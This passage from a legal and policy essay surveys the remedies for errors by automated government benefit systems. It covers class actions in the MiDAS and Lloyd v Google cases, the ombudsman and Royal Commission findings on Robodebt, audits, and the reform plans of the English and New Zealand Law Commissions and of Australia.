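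Class actions can also leave out most of the victims. In the federal MiDAS case, the court refused to certify a class, and by 2023 only four claimants remained. In *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), the US Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit ruled for the agency's supervisors because the state had offered those four several protections before taking any benefits away. English law is even less favourable to group claims. It has no general equivalent of the American class action, and in *Lloyd v Google* (2021) the Supreme Court rejected a mass data protection claim that did not prove loss or damage to each person.

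An ombudsman can investigate without charging the victims and can connect complaints that a court would hear separately. The Dutch ombudsman saw a pattern in 2017, two years before the courts changed their position. But ombudsmen usually make recommendations rather than orders, and they rely on agencies to be candid. Australia's ombudsman also reported on Robodebt in 2017 but did not resolve whether the scheme was lawful, and the Royal Commission later found that departments had set out to mislead the investigation.

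Auditors can look for errors before anyone complains, but they need to check for the right kinds. Michigan's auditor general had criticised the unemployment agency for missing overpayments and failing to collect fraud penalties, and Carr lists this among the pressures that led to MiDAS. A later audit found that the system had a very high error rate. Auditors of a benefits assistant should therefore count the people it wrongly turns away as well as the money it wrongly pays out, and should have the right to read the logs and run their own test cases on the live service.

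### Plans to change the law

The Law Commission will begin its project on automated decisions by identifying important systems and the legal barriers they face. It may recommend a general statute, separate reforms for particular departments or a guide to good practice. Tomlinson and McGurk expect the work to take several years.

Another of the Law Commission's projects concerns internal reviews, in which an agency reconsiders its own decisions. These reviews settle far more benefit, immigration and tax cases than courts and tribunals do. One aim of the project is to make agencies learn from the mistakes that reviews reveal, which could matter more to most claimants than a new right to sue. If reviewers keep reversing refusals with the same reason code, the agency can search for everyone who was refused under that code, including people who never asked for a review.

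In *Law Commission to review automated decision-making by government* (21 April 2026), the New Zealand Law Commission announced a review that it expected to start around the middle of the year. The country has no general law or standard for automated government decisions, and the commission's president, Mark Hickford, warned that agencies were dealing with the legal risks separately. Hickford wants a clear framework partly because uncertainty makes some agencies too cautious to use the technology.

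Australia's Robodebt Royal Commission recommended a consistent legal framework for automated decisions and a body with power to monitor and audit them. The government consulted on a framework in late 2024, but no general statute appears to have followed. In October 2024, the government replaced the tribunal whose rulings it had ignored during Robodebt. The new Administrative Review Tribunal has a panel for cases of wider importance, and its president can alert ministers to systemic problems. From 10 December 2026, amendments to the Privacy Act are due to require agencies to disclose in their privacy policies when they use computer programs in decisions that significantly affect people. Claimants will be able to learn from these policies that software may have played a part in such decisions, but not which version handled their case or whether the agency has since corrected it.
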